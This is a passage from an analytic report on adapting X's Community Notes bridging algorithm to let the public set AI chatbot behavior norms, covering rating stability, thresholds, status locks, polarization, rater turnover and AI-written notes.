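The open channel reaches a decision 12 times as fast as a yearly round. Including the three months that both then need for adoption and release, it is about 2.6 times as fast. It still saves five and a half months, which matters if people are being harmed every day. But most of the remaining delay is inside the company, so a better rating system could do little to shorten it. If the company cut adoption and release to one week, the open channel would be about eight times as fast overall.

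The open channel could also lose its advantage completely. If a company changes its norms only in December, a proposal that wins agreement in March and one that comes out of a consultation round in November will take effect on the same day. A company that wants the benefit of continuous input has to be willing to change its norms at any time of year.

More frequent rounds would save much of the same time. With four rounds a year, the average total time is only one month longer than with the open channel, though each round needs staff, participants and money. The combined design is slower than quarterly rounds because proposals have to wait for the panel. A company could avoid some of that delay by adopting urgent norms provisionally and asking the next panel to confirm or reject them.

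### When speed is useful

Speed is most useful when people start using a model in a way its developers didn't expect. Suppose a company adds a voice feature, and people with dementia mistake the chatbot for a relative. No earlier consultation would have asked about this, and waiting nine months for a norm would leave many families to cope alone. Relatives and nurses could describe the problem in an open channel within days. People with different politics might also agree quickly on what the chatbot should do, because the question isn't yet tied to an older dispute.

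In an emergency, even two weeks is too long. If a model starts telling people to take a dangerous dose of a common medicine, the company should correct it within hours. An open channel would still help by collecting reports, but the company should act on them without waiting for a bridging score, because the dose is dangerous whether or not opposed groups agree about it.

Faster input helps much less with long-running disagreements. Whether a chatbot should write erotica for adults or give its own view on abortion will probably be as contentious in six months as it is today. People may need that time to hear from those who would be affected and to test possible rules on real conversations. A company that already has a workable norm for such a subject loses little by waiting for the next panel.

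## Whether results hold still: status changes, locking and re-scoring

An item approved through an open channel can lose that approval just as quickly. X recalculates Community Notes scores about once an hour, so a note that readers can see may disappear within hours. Some of these reversals correct mistakes. Others may come from chance or from hostile raters, and a company that copied the system would then have AI behavior norms it couldn't depend on.

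### How often notes disappear

The main evidence comes from *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, in which Yuwei Chuai, Gabriele Lenzini and Nicolas Pröllochs examined 437,396 notes from late 2022 to mid-2024. X displayed 43,782 of these notes at some point, and 13,202 of those displayed (30.2%) later lost Helpful status and disappeared.

Slaughter and colleagues tracked 6,757 posts with Helpful notes in 2023 and found that 20.6% had at least one more change of status within 48 hours. The median change came 15.5 hours after the first note became Helpful. For posts that lost a note, about two-thirds of views came while a note was showing.

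In an earlier preprint on much the same notes, Chuai and colleagues found that 70.0% of notes that became Helpful kept that status, and called the notes' status "highly stable." The 2026 paper, which has some of the same authors, treats almost the same figure as a sign of vulnerability. For AI norms, this more cautious reading seems right. If a company adopted 95 norms, the number in Anthropic's public constitution, and 30.2% lost their support, it would have to reconsider about 29.

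The preprint also found that no note went from Helpful to Not Helpful. Notes that lost Helpful status went back to Needs More Ratings. Raters no longer agreed strongly enough that these notes were good, but they hadn't agreed that the notes were bad.

Notes on posts about health or politics were more likely to disappear than notes about economics or science. Notes also disappeared more often from posts by verified accounts, accounts with many followers and left-leaning authors. A norms channel might therefore be least stable on political and medical questions, where a company most needs the public's help.

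### How a score can fall by chance

A note can become Helpful with about ten ratings, so one or two more can change the result. In the simplified model of Community Notes used earlier, the baseline is 0.25 and each side has the same number of raters. If eight of ten raters find a note helpful, four from each side, its intercept is about 0.48. One more unfavorable rating from each side lowers it to 0.36, below the threshold of 0.40. With 100 ratings in the same proportions, the note would need 14 more unfavorable ratings to fall below the threshold.

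Early luck also makes a later fall in a note's score more likely. X can display a note soon after its score first becomes high enough, and a mediocre note may reach that score because its first few raters happened to like it. Later ratings will tend to lower the score, even if nobody has changed their mind. This could explain part of the 30.2%.

Ratings on other notes can also move a note's score, so very active raters may have wide influence. In *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026) ran X's public code on data up to December 2025, then ran it again without any ratings by the ten most active of about 1.3 million raters. Of 152,565 Helpful notes, 4,587 (3.0%) lost that status.

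When the researchers removed the 10,000 most active raters, the overlap between the old and new sets of Not Helpful notes fell to 69%. They describe this group as about 0.007% of raters, but the correct figure is nearly 0.8%, so the result is less surprising than it sounds. They also had to switch off X's status lock to run the test. On the live service, most of these notes would have been too old to change status.

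### What happens when a note goes public

Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs compared ratings in the four hours before and after X first displayed a note. The number of ratings immediately rose by 39.3%. The increase was 89.5% for notes that later disappeared and 17.3% for those that stayed.

The researchers then divided raters by how closely their rating history matched that of the note's author. They represented each rater with 200 learned numbers instead of the single position that Community Notes uses, which captured finer differences in viewpoint. In the eight-hour window, raters similar to the author supplied 26.5% of the ratings, opposed raters supplied 7.9%, and people in between supplied the rest.

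The researchers subtracted unfavorable ratings from favorable ones for each 15-minute period. After a note was displayed, this balance rose among similar and in-between raters but fell among opposed raters. The difference was largest for notes that later disappeared. If the initial changes had lasted four hours, such a note would have gained about nine net favorable ratings from similar and in-between raters and lost about one from opposed raters.

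A simple majority vote would have kept these notes up. Under a bridging rule, more support from people who think like the author may barely raise the intercept, while a few objections from the other side can lower it.

The balance is a difference between two counts, so it grows when more people rate, even if the same share of them approve. It therefore doesn't show that anyone became more or less favorable. Displaying the note may also have attracted people with stronger opinions than earlier raters.

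The researchers tested whether these ratings contributed to the disappearances by rerunning the scoring algorithm without some of them. Their version of the algorithm had reproduced X's actual status for 99.8% of notes. When they removed ratings that similar and opposed raters had given after the notes were displayed, the scores of vanished notes rose substantially, while those of surviving notes fell slightly. When they removed only the ratings from opposed raters, scores rose for both groups, but more for the vanished notes.

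### Disagreement, bias or coordination

Suppose the note about the city's libraries is now public, and three people on the opposite side from its author mark it not helpful. One follows the link and finds that the council has since closed a third branch. Another dislikes the note because it helps the mayor. The third votes it down because someone in a group chat asked people to. X's data show three "not helpful" ratings from similar-looking raters, though only the first rating responds to a mistake in the note.

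The researchers acknowledge that their data can't clearly separate individual bias, partisan disagreement and coordinated manipulation. They still think ideological or strategic rating is a more likely cause of the disappearances than poor notes. Ratings were favorable overall after display, and the balance among opposed raters fell even for notes that cited high-quality websites.

Neither point is very strong. A bridging rule exists because a majority can overlook what the other side notices, so overall approval doesn't show that the objections were unfair. A note writer can also cite a reliable website but misread it or miss the post's point. The re-scoring test is good evidence that opposed raters helped bring the notes down, but it can't show that the notes should have stayed up, because removing the people most likely to object will usually raise a score whether their objections are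 good or bad.

Asking raters for reasons could make a norms channel more informative. If opponents of a norm describe a conversation in which it would cause harm, others can test the example on the model. Reasons can be insincere too, but a concrete example is useful whoever supplies it.

### How X limits status changes

X uses one rule before it displays a note, another while the note is up, and a third after two weeks.

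Before X displays a note that has reached the threshold, a statistical model predicts whether the note will later fall below it. X trained the model on notes that had qualified as Helpful at some point. Its inputs include how raters from different parts of the polarity axis voted, which tags they chose and whether the ratings arrived in a burst. Since March 18, 2025, X has also included ratings of other notes on the same post. If raters have repeatedly said that a post needs no note, the next note on it may fail for the same reason.

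The model can delay a note but can't reject it. On March 3, 2025, X raised the maximum delay from 30 minutes to three hours and made every note wait at least 30 minutes. While a note waits, X shows it as a preview to attract ratings. X also let the model delay up to 60% of the notes that would turn out to be stable, up from 25%.

These changes came after the period in which 30.2% of displayed notes disappeared, so the share may be lower now. But a preview may not reach people who rate notes only once they are public, and their ratings seem to matter a great deal.

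For a norm, which takes months to test and train on, a company could stretch the three hours to three weeks at little cost.

### A margin against small changes

Once a note is Helpful, X's public scoring code lets it keep that status until its score falls at least 0.01 below the threshold that applies. A note that needed 0.40 to become Helpful therefore stays up at 0.395 and disappears if it falls to 0.39.

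Suppose a note's score is centered exactly on 0.40 and varies by chance, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.01. Assume also that each hourly update is independent of the others:

| Margin | Score at which the note disappears | Chance at each update | Average time until it disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 50% | 2 hours |
| 0.01 | 0.39 | 16% | 6 hours |
| 0.02 | 0.38 | 2.3% | 44 hours |
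| 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.1% | 31 days |

With this much random variation, a margin of 0.01 only slows the flickering. A margin of 0.03 almost stops it, because a score has to fall three standard deviations below its center to cross the threshold.

Each real update reuses nearly all the ratings from the hour before, so updates aren't independent. A real score would probably drift slowly, crossing the line less often than in the table but staying below it for longer.

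A wider margin also keeps bad notes up longer. If raters discover that a note's source is fake and its score falls from 0.40 by 0.005 an hour, the note comes down after two hours with a margin of 0.01 and after six with a margin of 0.03. If the score stops falling at 0.38, the note stays up under the wider margin, while another note that has reached 0.38 but never 0.40 stays hidden despite having the same score.

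### The two-week lock

According to Razuvayevskaya and colleagues, X locks a note's status two weeks after the author writes the note. Nudo and colleagues say X does this to save computing power, since it would otherwise have to keep re-scoring every old note.

The lock also keeps old decisions from changing when the pool of raters changes. Without it, a note from 2023 could disappear because a few very active raters joined or left in 2026. But later raters also can't change the status of a note that has become outdated. If the city reopens its two library branches a month later, the note about their closure will still be on the post.

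A permanent lock matters little once most people have stopped reading a post, but it would do much more harm with an AI norm, because the norm stays in use.

### Flickering and frozen norms

A norm that chatbots should refuse to play a user's dead relative might pass the threshold in January, fall below it in March and pass again in May. If the company needs three months to train and release a model, the version based on January's result will come out in April, when the norm has officially lapsed. A business that offers such conversations to grieving families wouldn't know whether it could keep operating.

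The company could avoid this by publishing the score every day but changing the rule only after the score had crossed the threshold and stayed on the other side for, say, two months. People could then see support weakening long before the model's behavior changed.

It could also base decisions on the average score over the past 30 days. If daily scores varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.01, the standard deviation of their average would be only about 0.002, so even a narrow margin would prevent most accidental changes. Averaging would help less if scores drifted, but it would still smooth out brief surges in voting. Unlike a wide margin, it wouldn't protect a norm whose support had settled at 0.38. The average would also respond slowly to real changes in opinion.

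But a norm frozen in 2026 would still reflect what people imagined before they had any experience with simulations of their dead parents. By 2028, many people may have talked to one, and grief counselors may have learned whom this helps and whom it harms. New users of the chatbot would also be subject to a rule they had never been able to rate.

Keeping every norm open is also an incomplete answer. A post can go without a note, but a chatbot that loses a norm still has to do something when a user asks it to speak as their mother. The company has to decide in advance whether the model will then return to an older rule or use its own judgment. Otherwise, a lack of agreement about the public's norm could automatically restore the company's preferred behavior.

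### When to reopen a norm

One option is to lock a norm but reopen it when someone presents new evidence. For the norm on dead relatives, the evidence could be a clinical trial or a series of documented cases in which refusals caused distress. This rule prevents people who lost a vote from demanding a new one every month. But somebody has to decide what counts as new evidence, and a company might dismiss whatever it finds inconvenient. The randomly selected panel in the combined design would be a better judge. People can also change their values without any new facts, and under this rule they couldn't reopen the question.

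Every norm could come up for review after a fixed time, such as a year, so that nobody has to judge when a review is needed. But a harmful norm might then last for most of that year, and campaigners would know when to prepare. The workload would also be heavy, since a company with 95 norms would have to review almost two a week. If norms expired unless people renewed them, an uncontroversial one could lapse because nobody bothered to rate it. It would be safer to keep a norm in force unless its review ends in a decision to remove it.

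The company could instead set a higher bar for reversing a norm than for keeping it. In the simplified model with equal numbers of raters on each side, an intercept of 0.40 requires about 71% support from both. If the company dropped a norm only when its intercept fell below 0.30, it would keep the norm until support fell below about 60%. This margin is wide, but a large loss of support would still remove the norm.

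A much stricter version would keep the norm in force until a proposal to repeal it reached 0.40. If everyone who stopped supporting the norm favored repeal, support would have to fall to about 29% on both sides before the proposal passed, so a norm that only 40% of people still wanted would remain in force. This might suit a rule that protects a vulnerable minority, since a temporary change of mood couldn't remove it. For most norms, it would give too much power to whoever took part first.

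A reasonable compromise would be to use the score to decide when to reopen a norm, but not whether to repeal it. If the 30-day average fell below 0.37, the norm would stay in force and go to the next panel, which would hear why support had fallen. Strong new evidence could bring a norm to a panel sooner, and every norm would be reviewed after three years even if its score hadn't moved. With 95 norms and a panel every six months, the scheduled reviews would add about 16 norms to each panel's work. That is too many to debate at length, but the panel could renew the uncontroversial ones together and spend its time on those still in dispute.

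## What happens to questions on which groups stay divided

Margins and review dates matter only for approved norms, and on the most divisive questions every proposal may fail. If each group supports only its own side's proposals, a bridging rule approves none of them, however many people vote.

In *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, the misinformation researcher Renée DiResta describes a case from June 2026. A post falsely claimed that one challenger had received none of 24,000 votes, which its author considered proof of cheating. The post got 4.6 million views. People and AI writers proposed more than 50 notes correcting it. The notes had enough ratings, but the raters disagreed, so X showed none of them.

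### Political notes on X

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, examined how common this is. They fitted the Community Notes model to the 1.9 million notes and 135 million ratings that X had released by March 2025. To measure politics independently of the ratings, they looked at which members of parliament each X account followed. They had enough data to compare the two measures in 13 countries, including the United States, Japan, Brazil and Poland.

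In the United States, 95% of notes on posts by Republican members of Congress fell on one side of the polarity axis, and almost 95% of notes on posts by Democrats fell on the other. The pattern was weaker for ordinary accounts but appeared in every country. The political measure correctly ordered two authors whose notes fell on opposite sides about 81% of the time, versus 50% for guessing. The axis therefore follows each country's main political divide fairly closely, so the disputes it blocks are mostly the central political ones.

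About 12% of the notes that called a post misleading became Helpful. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti then compared notes about four national elections with all notes written in the same weeks:

| Election | Election notes that became Helpful | All notes that became Helpful |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

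The last column includes the election notes, so the gap between election notes and other notes is larger than the table shows. Rates also varied widely by subject. In the United States, 39% of notes about scams became Helpful, compared with 5.5% of notes about Israel and the Palestinians.

The word "undermoderate" in the paper's title implies that the failed notes should have appeared, but the researchers didn't check whether those notes were accurate. In the United States, Britain and France, the word "opinion" was unusually rare in notes that became Helpful, so some of the failed notes may have argued with an opinion instead of correcting a fact. The researchers found election notes by searching for keywords such as "president" for the United States and "tax" for Britain. Their figures therefore describe national politics in general as much as elections.

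### What NewsGuard counted

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, started with posts it had already judged false. In October 2026, it reported that Community Notes had failed to flag 93.1% of false claims about the US midterm elections, according to *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP in The Straits Times. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026) instead describes the figure as a share of posts.

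Counting posts and counting claims can give different failure rates, because many posts can repeat one claim. NewsGuard was following 27 false claims, and posts spreading 23 of them went unflagged, so the failure rate by claim would be 85%.

AFP gave no sample size but reported that 13 posts had notes. If those 13 were the remaining 6.9%, NewsGuard examined about 188 posts. EconoTimes' *X Accounted for 55% of Tracked Midterm False-Claim Appearances, NewsGuard Says* (2026) mentions 382 appearances of the same claims, but that number comes from a separate tracker covering 12 platforms.

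Coincidentally, 6.9% of US election notes also became Helpful in 2024. The two figures measure different things, because several people can propose notes on the same post and many false posts get no proposed note. NewsGuard's figure shows that readers of these posts rarely saw a correction, but not how often this was because raters were divided, since some posts may have had no proposed notes or too few ratings.

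Coverage was also low in Europe. Science Feedback's *Despite Community Notes, most content reviewed by fact-checkers in Europe goes unaddressed* looked at 894 posts on X that professional fact-checkers had found false or misleading around the 2024 European Parliament elections. Only 11.7% had a note or a similar label. Another 19.5% had disappeared from X, and some users may have deleted their posts because of a note.

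Political content can still pass a bridging rule. Meta based the rating system for its own Community Notes on X's public algorithm. *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians* (Mantzarlis, 2026) covers 6,519 notes that appeared on Facebook, Instagram and Threads in the month before the midterms, 1,669 of them about US politics. Some corrected politicians, but many offered opinions or unnecessary context. The collection includes only published notes, so it can't show what share of proposed political notes failed.

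### Whether no answer is safer than a partisan one

In a report before the 2024 US election, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, blamed the agreement requirement for missing notes on divisive subjects (CCDH, 2024). Keith Coleman replied that a high bar keeps notes effective and trusted by people with different perspectives, and that thousands of notes on elections and politics had met it that year (Deccan Herald, *Elon Musk's X ineffective against surge in US election misinformation*, 2024).

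Coleman has a strong argument. With a lower bar, X would probably have corrected the false claim in Los Angeles, but it would also have published more notes attacking one side or the other, since raters tend to approve criticism of their political opponents. Readers who saw a few unfair political notes might stop trusting the notes about scams, which work well now. De la Fuente and colleagues similarly conclude that the features that make people trust Community Notes also limit what it can do on polarizing subjects.

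But showing no note still helps someone, and in Los Angeles it helped the person who posted the false claim. A bridging rule doesn't by itself determine how much disagreement is too much. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti point out that X decides how often no note appears, because it chooses the threshold and the penalties in the model.

### Whether raters adapt to the rule

Defenders of bridging can also hope that it will make raters less partisan, because people have less reason to write or praise one-sided notes if one-sided support no longer gets a note published. In *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, Anna Bertani, Saeedeh Mohammadi and Taha Yasseri looked for such a change after Twitter dropped majority rule at the end of February 2022. Twitter told raters in a banner that notes now needed agreement between people who had sometimes disagreed in the past.

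The researchers compared the eight months before the switch with the seven months after it. They estimated positions on the polarity axis from 4,139 notes and 2,196 raters in the first period and 4,666 notes and 2,171 raters in the second. In both periods raters tended to cluster toward two opposite ends, though less strongly after the switch.

They also built a network of who rated whom. If one person usually found another's notes helpful, the tie between them was positive, and if the person usually rejected them, it was negative. The researchers left out ties that were too uncertain to classify. They then divided everyone into the two camps that left the fewest misfits, meaning positive ties between the camps or negative ties within one. To see how many misfits chance alone would produce, they shuffled the positive and negative labels and repeated the search:

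alignment = 1 − (misfits in the real network / average misfits in the shuffled networks)

A score of 1 would mean two perfectly separate camps. Alignment fell from 0.740 to 0.649, so misfits in the real network rose from 26% to 35% of the number in the shuffled ones. The camps were still easy to see, but more ratings crossed between them, making raters less predictable by camp. Raters also became harsher, with negative ties rising from 32% to 39% of the total.

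Some of this change may have come from newcomers, since the number of people rating notes doubled. Bertani and colleagues found changes in the same direction among people who rated in both periods, though these raters' positions shifted less. No comparison group kept the old rule, and the researchers don't claim to have proved that the algorithm caused the change. Russia also invaded Ukraine four days before the switch, which gave raters a large new subject that may have divided them differently.

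Even if the algorithm caused the change, raters still disagreed about some notes. The bridging rule gave a status to a growing share of notes over the months, but still a smaller share than majority rule would have. Outside evaluators rated the later notes somewhat higher than the earlier ones, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

Rewarding raters may also make agreement on hard subjects less likely. Contributors must earn "rating impact" before they can write notes, and they gain it when their ratings match the status a note eventually receives. Bertani and colleagues suggest that this encourages negative ratings, because a rater can reject a note for one obvious flaw but has to check the sources before approving it. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) found that after X introduced rating impact, notes on controversial subjects became less likely to reach Helpful status than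 other notes. Raters who want rating impact have little reason to spend time on notes that will probably never get a status. A company that rewarded raters of AI norms in the same way might lose the careful raters it needs most.

### Why a model can't wait for agreement

If raters can't agree on a note, the post stays as it was, and readers can still look for the facts elsewhere. But a model has to respond in some way whether or not the public agrees on a norm, and even a refusal affects the person who asked.

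Disagreement also means something different in the two cases. The claim about the 24,000 votes was false, so the raters who blocked the notes were wrong or didn't care. Better evidence can sometimes help in such disputes. In the United States, 21.3% of notes that cited professional fact-checkers became Helpful, well above the average. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the share was 26.9% for right-leaning writers and 17.6% for left-leaning ones. Left-leaning contributors cite fact-checkers more often, so a citation from a right-leaning contributor may be more convincing because it is less expected.

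No fact-checker can determine how much a parent should know about a teenager's health. Disagreement about norms is therefore often more reasonable than disagreement about notes, but it is also harder to tolerate.

### When no proposal passes

Suppose a 15-year-old asks a chatbot how to get contraception without their parents finding out. People in an open channel propose three norms, and raters fall into two groups of equal size:

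| Proposed norm | Support in group A | Support in group B |
|---|---|---|
| Answer fully, including where to go | 85% | 20% |
| Tell the teenager to ask a parent | 15% | 80% |
| Explain the methods and suggest talking to a doctor or nurse | 55% | 60% |

In the simplified model of Community Notes, a proposal needs about 71% support from both groups, so all three fail. Each company's existing text then stays in force, so the result depends on what the company happened to write before the vote. If that text requires the model to answer fully, the model will keep doing so, although only 20% of group B approves. If another company's text requires the model to send teenagers to their parents, the same votes will leave that rule in place with 15% support in group A.

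The third norm has majority support in both groups, but it can't replace either text. The existing text would fail the same test, but the test is never applied to it. An existing rule can also stay in place by default when no algorithm is involved. When OpenAI postponed its decision on erotica for adults after its 2025 consultation, its restriction remained, even though participants had supported a change.

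A company could use this to keep almost all its own rules by opening a channel to everyone and setting a very high threshold in the name of broad agreement. People who like the current text could also protect it by voting against every alternative, including compromises they would otherwise accept.

Deleting the disputed norm wouldn't solve the problem, because the model would still have to answer the teenager. It would fall back on its training and on broader principles such as "be helpful" and "avoid harm," which the company also chose.

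A fairer method would put the existing text on the ballot without special protection. The company could adopt whichever option had the highest support in its less favorable group. The third norm would win, with 55% against 20% and 15%. This method always produces a result, but that result may be a poor compromise. For example, a teenager who learns about several methods but not where to get them may be little better off. The method would also reward vague proposals, as other bridging rules do.

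For some disputes, the company could let users choose, as OpenAI already does with many defaults. People who want a chatbot's own opinion on abortion could turn that on. But the contraception question involves a parent and a child who may want opposite settings, so the company would still have to decide whose choice counts.

The randomly selected panel in the combined design seems better suited to such a case, if it considers the existing text alongside the alternatives. It could also choose a temporary rule and ask for evidence about its effects.

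Until the panel meets, the company should label the existing norm as its own choice on a question that divides the public, and publish the votes. It should also separate divided proposals from those that too few people have rated, since the Community Notes status "Needs More Ratings" covers both. The label wouldn't change what the teenager hears, but it would keep the company from presenting a lack of agreement as support for the norm.

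### When both sides agree on something wrong

Opposed groups can also agree on a bad rule. Both might think a chatbot should call the police whenever someone mentions suicide, without knowing whether this would stop people from asking for help. Tech Policy Press' *Community Notes and its Narrow Understanding of Disinformation* questions whether consensus is a worthy aim even for moderating false posts.

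The Columbia Journalism Review reports that a recent note wrongly disputed an MSNBC video of a "No Kings" protest. This is weak evidence for the objection, because a screenshot of the note spread before raters had finished judging it, so opposed groups had not approved the error. Studies have found that the notes the algorithm selects usually match the judgments of professional fact-checkers. Norms are harder to check, so a company would have to watch what happens after it adopts one. For a rule about suicide, it could ask crisis counselors to review conversations and see whether people stop talking when the chatbot mentions the police.

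Minorities are a harder problem, because a bridging rule protects only the groups its software detects. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti note that people with different politics may support the same soccer team, so they can look diverse when they rate a note about a match even though they share a bias.

The same thing could happen to people who take opioids for chronic pain. Suppose they make up 2% of raters on both the left and the right, and someone proposes that chatbots should refuse all questions about opioid doses. If 90% of other raters and 5% of patients support the proposal, it has about 88% support on each side. It passes easily, though almost everyone who depends on the information opposes it.

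A majority vote would also approve this norm, so the example doesn't favor simple counting over bridging. Polis could do better if the patients' votes on other statements were distinctive enough to place them in their own group. They could then block the proposal, but Polis usually finds only two groups, and a group this small would rarely be one of them.

A company could protect some interests in advance, for example with a rule that no vote can stop a model from giving people safety information about their own prescriptions. It could also ask the people most affected by a proposed norm to test it before adoption. Pain patients and their doctors, for example, could try it on real questions and report where it leaves someone in danger. Someone would still have to choose which groups to consult, and the company shouldn't choose alone if it wrote the rule those groups object to.

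## Who is in the crowd, and how the measured divide shifts over time

Bridging software finds opposed groups in participants' ratings, so the groups can change when the participants do. A norm that passes this year may have bridged a different divide from one that passed last year, even if the code and the threshold are the same.

### When one side leaves

Suppose an AI company's norms channel has 200 raters, half conservative and half progressive. Of the 100 progressives, 50 care most about privacy and 50 about safety. Someone proposes that a chatbot should always say "undocumented immigrants" instead of "illegal immigrants." In each progressive faction 90% support this, compared with 10% of conservatives.

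Most disagreement in the channel is between conservatives and progressives, so the polarity axis puts them at opposite ends. Then the conservatives lose interest and leave. When the software learns the axis again from the remaining raters, the largest disagreement is about whether a chatbot should report users who describe a crime. The privacy and safety factions now occupy the two ends. In the simplified model of Community Notes, the immigration norm goes from failing to passing:

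| | Before the conservatives leave | After they leave |
|---|---|---|
| Ends of the axis | Conservatives and progressives | Privacy and safety progressives |
| Support at each end | 10% and 90% | 90% and 90% |
| Intercept | 0.22 | 0.57 |
| Reaches the 0.40 threshold | No | Yes |

Nobody changed their mind about immigration. The two factions disagree about other things, so the software correctly finds agreement between opposed groups, but those groups aren't the ones most people would have in mind.

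The company could keep the conservatives' old ratings in the data. The remaining raters would then stay together at one end of the axis, and the model would attribute their support for a new norm mostly to viewpoint. A norm that 90% of them liked would have an intercept of only about 0.11. Even a norm they all liked wouldn't pass, so the channel would approve nothing new until some conservatives came back. This protection would also fade as newcomers arrived who had rated few of the same proposals as the people who left.

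The axis can also change without anyone leaving. Suppose 80% of raters are progressive, and an argument about AI companions splits both progressives and conservatives. If most ratings concern that argument, the axis may come to separate people who like AI companions from people who fear them, with four progressives for every conservative at each end. The immigration norm would then have 74% support at both ends and would pass.

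### Where the software puts the center

The earlier example of notes P and Q fixed the raters at +1 and −1. The real software has to learn their positions, including which position counts as zero. Gamba, Ha and colleagues (2026) prove in *Can Ideologues Agree on Quality?* that ratings alone can't determine this.

Their example has raters at three positions, −0.5 (left-leaning), 0 (neutral) and 2 (far right). Note A has a quality of 0.8 and a leaning of −1 (left), and Note B has a quality of 0.6 and a leaning of +1 (right). Each rating is the note's quality plus the rater's position multiplied by the note's leaning, so the neutral rater gives A 0.8 and B 0.6.

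Moving the zero point one unit to the right puts the raters at −1.5, −1 and 1. If A's quality becomes −0.2 and B's becomes 1.6, all six ratings stay the same but B is now the better note, so we can't tell from the ratings which version is true.

Gamba and colleagues show, under some simplifying assumptions, that the penalties on large numbers put zero somewhere between the truly neutral position and the average rater's position. In their simulations, when note quality and rater position were penalized equally, zero was about halfway unless the crowd was very lopsided. A crowd that leans right therefore gives right-leaning notes an advantage. Community Notes penalizes intercepts, which include note quality, more heavily, and this should reduce the advantage without removing it. The researchers didn't measure the effect in X's own ratings.

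Unlike a fact-checking note, a norm has no hidden quality score for an unbiased rater to find. Gamba and colleagues point out that the same mathematics can describe a system that combines people's preferences, in which case the average rater is a reasonable center if the raters represent the public. A company that uses the method for norms chooses whose position counts as neutral when it recruits raters and sets the penalties.

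Outside information can hold the center in place. For notes, researchers have suggested using examples that experts have already judged. For norms, the company could use ratings from a random sample of the public.

### What the axis separates

On X, the axis roughly follows the left-right divide in all 13 countries where Bouchaud and Ramaciotti could check it. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) tested whether one axis is enough by hiding 2% of the ratings in a July 2026 data release and trying to predict them. The typical error was 0.377 with no axis, 0.309 with one, 0.290 with two and 0.289 with three. The second axis therefore captures a real pattern in the ratings, while a third adds almost nothing. Twitter had found little benefit from a second axis in 2022, but it had far less data.

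They interpret the second axis as trust in institutions, because notes about COVID vaccines and the war in Ukraine lie furthest out on it. They also tested the axis by learning raters' positions from eight other subjects and using them to predict ratings on these two. Adding the second axis improved the predictions more than adding the first had. This is good evidence that raters differ in a lasting way that a single axis misses. Their interpretation of the axis is less certain, since nobody asked the raters whether they trust institutions.

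The difference shows up in what X publishes. Andreou and Sirivianos found that, among notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided left from right, X published 71.5% of those that also divided raters little on the trust axis, but only 11.7% of those that divided them most. Some of the unpublished notes may simply have been worse, and a two-axis model also gave them low intercepts.

A norm that chatbots should follow the advice of public health agencies could divide people in this way. If those who distrust such agencies stayed out of the channel, left and right might agree on the norm, and the company would have no sign that an opposed group was missing.

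Participation also varies by language. Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo (2025), in *Community Notes*, classified 671,358 notes from September 2024 to June 2025 and found that 62% were in English. Only 391 were in Hindi, although India is among the countries that post most on X. Among languages with more than 1,000 notes, the share that became Helpful ranged from 5.8% in Polish to 24.3% in Serbian. X uses different scoring models for newer and smaller communities to help their notes pass, but 42 of the 48 languages with fewer than 100 notes had no Helpful notes.

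A shortage of raters seems to limit small communities more than a lack of agreement does. Andreou and Sirivianos found that Greek notes had a median of 19 ratings, about half the worldwide figure, and that 7.8% were published, compared with 10.9% worldwide. After they adjusted for the number of ratings, the Greek rate rose to 11.7%. An AI company would have to choose between a separate channel for Greek speakers, which might be too small to approve anything, and a worldwide channel, in which people who write in English could decide what counts as the main divide.

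### Who stays

Anyone who meets X's requirements can join Community Notes, but a small group contributes a large share of the notes and ratings. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2026) reports 227,702 authors and 1.6 million notes in the program's first four years. One apparently automated account wrote 33,186 notes, mostly warnings about cryptocurrency scams.

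Many note writers also leave. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025) examines how well the program recruits and keeps them. Mantzarlis gives the main figures in an article for Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, titled *Community fact-checking on X survived Elon Musk. It may not survive AI*. Between 30,000 and 40,000 people wrote at least one note in a typical month of 2024, and the number mostly fell in 2025. Of those who began in the first half of 2023, 63% were still active six months later, compared with 44% of those who began in the second half of 2024.

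The researchers suspected that people stop writing notes when X doesn't publish the ones they've written. To test this, they compared authors whose first note scored just above the 0.40 threshold with those whose first note scored just below it. The notes should have been about equally good, but X published only those above the threshold. Publication made an author 5% more likely to write again. The effect is real but small, so most authors who leave probably have other reasons.

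These figures cover authors, but the axis depends on raters. The figures also don't show whether one political side leaves faster. If the people who leave resemble those who stay, turnover does little harm. But if one side of an evenly divided crowd kept 63% of its members after six months and the other kept 44%, the split would become 59 to 41.

A company that reported only how many people had joined its norms channel could easily miss such a change. Almost 1.3 million people had enrolled in Community Notes by late 2025, but only about 280,000 had ever written a note. The company should publish the number of people who rated something in the past month, broken down by opinion group.

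### AI writers

AI writers joined Community Notes while many human authors were leaving. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by the US think tank R Street Institute, found that 24 active AI accounts wrote 31,464 notes from September 2025 to March 2026, or 7.4% of the total. Of the AI-written notes, 18.0% became Helpful, compared with 8.9% of notes by people.

The AI-written share of the notes that readers could see grew quickly. Columbia Journalism Review reported an early count of eight AI accounts writing 5% to 10% of the notes visible each day. By February 2026, the AI share was about 23%, according to Silverman and Mantzarlis (2026), in *Briefing*. Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* reported that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of visible notes in the first three weeks of May.

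| Period | Source | AI share of notes written | AI share of visible notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 to March 2026 | R Street Institute | 7.4% | 13.9% |
| Early February 2026 | Silverman and Mantzarlis | Not given | About 23% |
| March 2026 | R Street Institute | 12.7% | Not given |
| First three weeks of May 2026 | Indicator | Not given | 50.3% |

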